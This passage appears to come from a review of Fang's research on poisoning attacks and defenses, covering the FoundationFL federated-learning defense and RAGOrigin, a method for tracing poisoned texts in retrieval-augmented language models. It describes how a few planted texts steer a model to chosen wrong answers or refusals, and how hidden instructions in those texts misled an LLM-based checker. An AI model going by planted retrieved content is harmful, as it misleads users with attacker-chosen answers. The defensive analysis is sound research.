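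FoundationFL has the advantage of not needing the trusted dataset that FLTrust depends on, but it does need a majority of honest clients. With 45% of clients malicious, the error on MNIST stayed at or below 12%, but with 50% it reached 64% for trimmed mean and 27% for median under the attack designed for Krum. Fang and colleagues dismissed the 50% case as unrealistic, citing *Back to the Drawing Board*, but by that paper's standards their default of 20% is also far too high.

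Besides the usual bowl-shaped error surface, the mathematical guarantee assumes that the server generates the extra updates from its own clean dataset. The actual method copies an update from a client that may be malicious, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks. When the researchers used only the selected update to change the model, the Krum attack raised the error from 8% to 91%, which suggests that the server often selected a malicious one.

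Trimmed mean and median protected the full method in that test, but they may not always be enough. With 100 clients and 50 copies, an attacker who controls 26 clients and gets one of their updates selected for copying accounts for 76 of the 150 values, a majority. None of the attacks in the experiments was designed to get a malicious update selected. The two that Fang and colleagues call adaptive come from a paper published in 2019, before FoundationFL existed. The FLTrust experiments were a harder test because they included an attack built around that defense's own formula.

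Fang and colleagues also did not test FoundationFL against PoisonedFL. They cite PoisonedFL as evidence that complex aggregation rules remain vulnerable, but the fake-client attack they tested was the older MPAF. Under that attack, FoundationFL combined with trimmed mean reduced the error from 23% to 5%. The worked example gives some reason for concern, since trimmed mean still came out lower than the honest average and PoisonedFL relies on accumulating small errors of this kind in one direction.

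### Poisoned texts in language models

Fang's recent work also covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from texts fetched from a knowledge database. An attacker can plant texts in a source such as Wikipedia so that the system gives a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. Fang is the last author and one of two corresponding authors. The two first authors, who contributed equally, are at Nankai University in China.

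The realism objection is weaker here because the attacker needs so few texts. In the experiments, adding five poisoned texts per question to databases of millions of texts produced the wrong answer 69% to 99% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts, it did so 77% to 98% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues' system, RAGOrigin, starts after an attack has succeeded and a user has reported the wrong answer. To narrow the search, it first ranks all texts by their similarity to the question and gives them to the language model in groups of five, checking whether each group produces the same wrong answer. It stops once half the groups tried so far have not produced that answer. For example, if the first group produces it and the second doesn't, RAGOrigin examines only those ten texts.

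It then gives each text three scores:

- **Embedding similarity (ES)** is how close the text is to the question according to the search system.
- **Semantic correlation (SC)** is how well a second language model can predict the words of the question after reading the text.
- **Generation influence (GC)** is how likely that second model is to give the reported wrong answer after reading the text and the question.

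RAGOrigin puts the three on a common scale, by measuring how far each lies from its average in standard deviations, and takes their mean:

RS = (ES + SC + GC) / 3.

A text that gets into the search results and pushes the model toward the wrong answer should score high on all three. Zhang and colleagues found that using only one of the scores gave poor and inconsistent results. RAGOrigin then uses a clustering algorithm to split the texts into two groups by score and labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned, so nobody has to set a threshold or know how many texts are poisoned.

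They compared RAGOrigin with six other methods on nine attacks. One flags texts with unusually long numerical representations (embedding norm), and another flags improbable wording (perplexity). Self-RAG uses a language model to judge whether a text supports the answer, and RobustRAG looks for shared keywords. PFDNN adapts a method for finding poisoned training data, and RAGForensics has a language model identify poisoned texts directly. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages across the nine attacks. A false positive is a harmless text labeled as poisoned, and a false negative is a poisoned text labeled as harmless.

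| Method | Natural Questions: accuracy | False positives | False negatives | HotpotQA: accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding norm | 37–79 | 9–28 | 37–100 | 60–69 | 8–23 | 81–100 |
| Perplexity | 50–64 | 0 | 100 | 77–100 | 0 | 0–100 |
| Self-RAG | 48–85 | 0–94 | 0–49 | 63–94 | 0–33 | 4–98 |
| RobustRAG | 63–100 | 0–47 | 0–29 | 84–100 | 0–15 | 0–49 |
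| PFDNN | 65–95 | 11–50 | 0–9 | 55–79 | 28–55 | 0–15 |
| RAGForensics | 29–98 | 0–5 | 0–80 | 22–99 | 0–6 | 0–87 |
| RAGOrigin | 98–100 | 0–3 | 0 | 97–100 | 0–3 | 0 |

On Natural Questions, the perplexity method missed every poisoned text but still had an accuracy of at least 50%, so at most half of the texts it examined were poisoned. The accuracy figures seem to apply to the small set of texts left after the search has narrowed, not to the whole database.

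RAGForensics, the closest competing method, was nearly as accurate as RAGOrigin against the five attacks that plant a specific false answer, but failed against the four meant to make the system refuse to answer. Zhang and colleagues explain that the instructions hidden in those poisoned texts also misled the model checking them. RAGOrigin avoids this by measuring probabilities instead of prompting a model to judge the texts.

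Removing the texts that RAGOrigin identified cut the success rate of every attack to 1% or less on both datasets. This works because the poisoned texts are separate entries in the database and haven't changed the language model. A poisoned federated model is harder to repair because the damage is in its parameters.

RAGOrigin took about two seconds per reported answer, on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. It was at least 98% accurate on Natural Questions even when users phrased the question differently from the attacker. It doesn't need access to the inner workings of the language model that gave the answer, so a company can use it with a commercial model. Zhang and colleagues designed three attacks to evade RAGOrigin and report that it withstood them.

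RAGOrigin's main weakness is that it relies on the user's report. The experiments assume that users report honestly and that poisoning caused the wrong answer. The clustering step always produces two groups, so RAGOrigin would flag some texts as poisoned even if the model's own mistake caused the wrong answer. A company would first need to check separately for poisoning, or it could delete accurate texts because a user complained about an answer.
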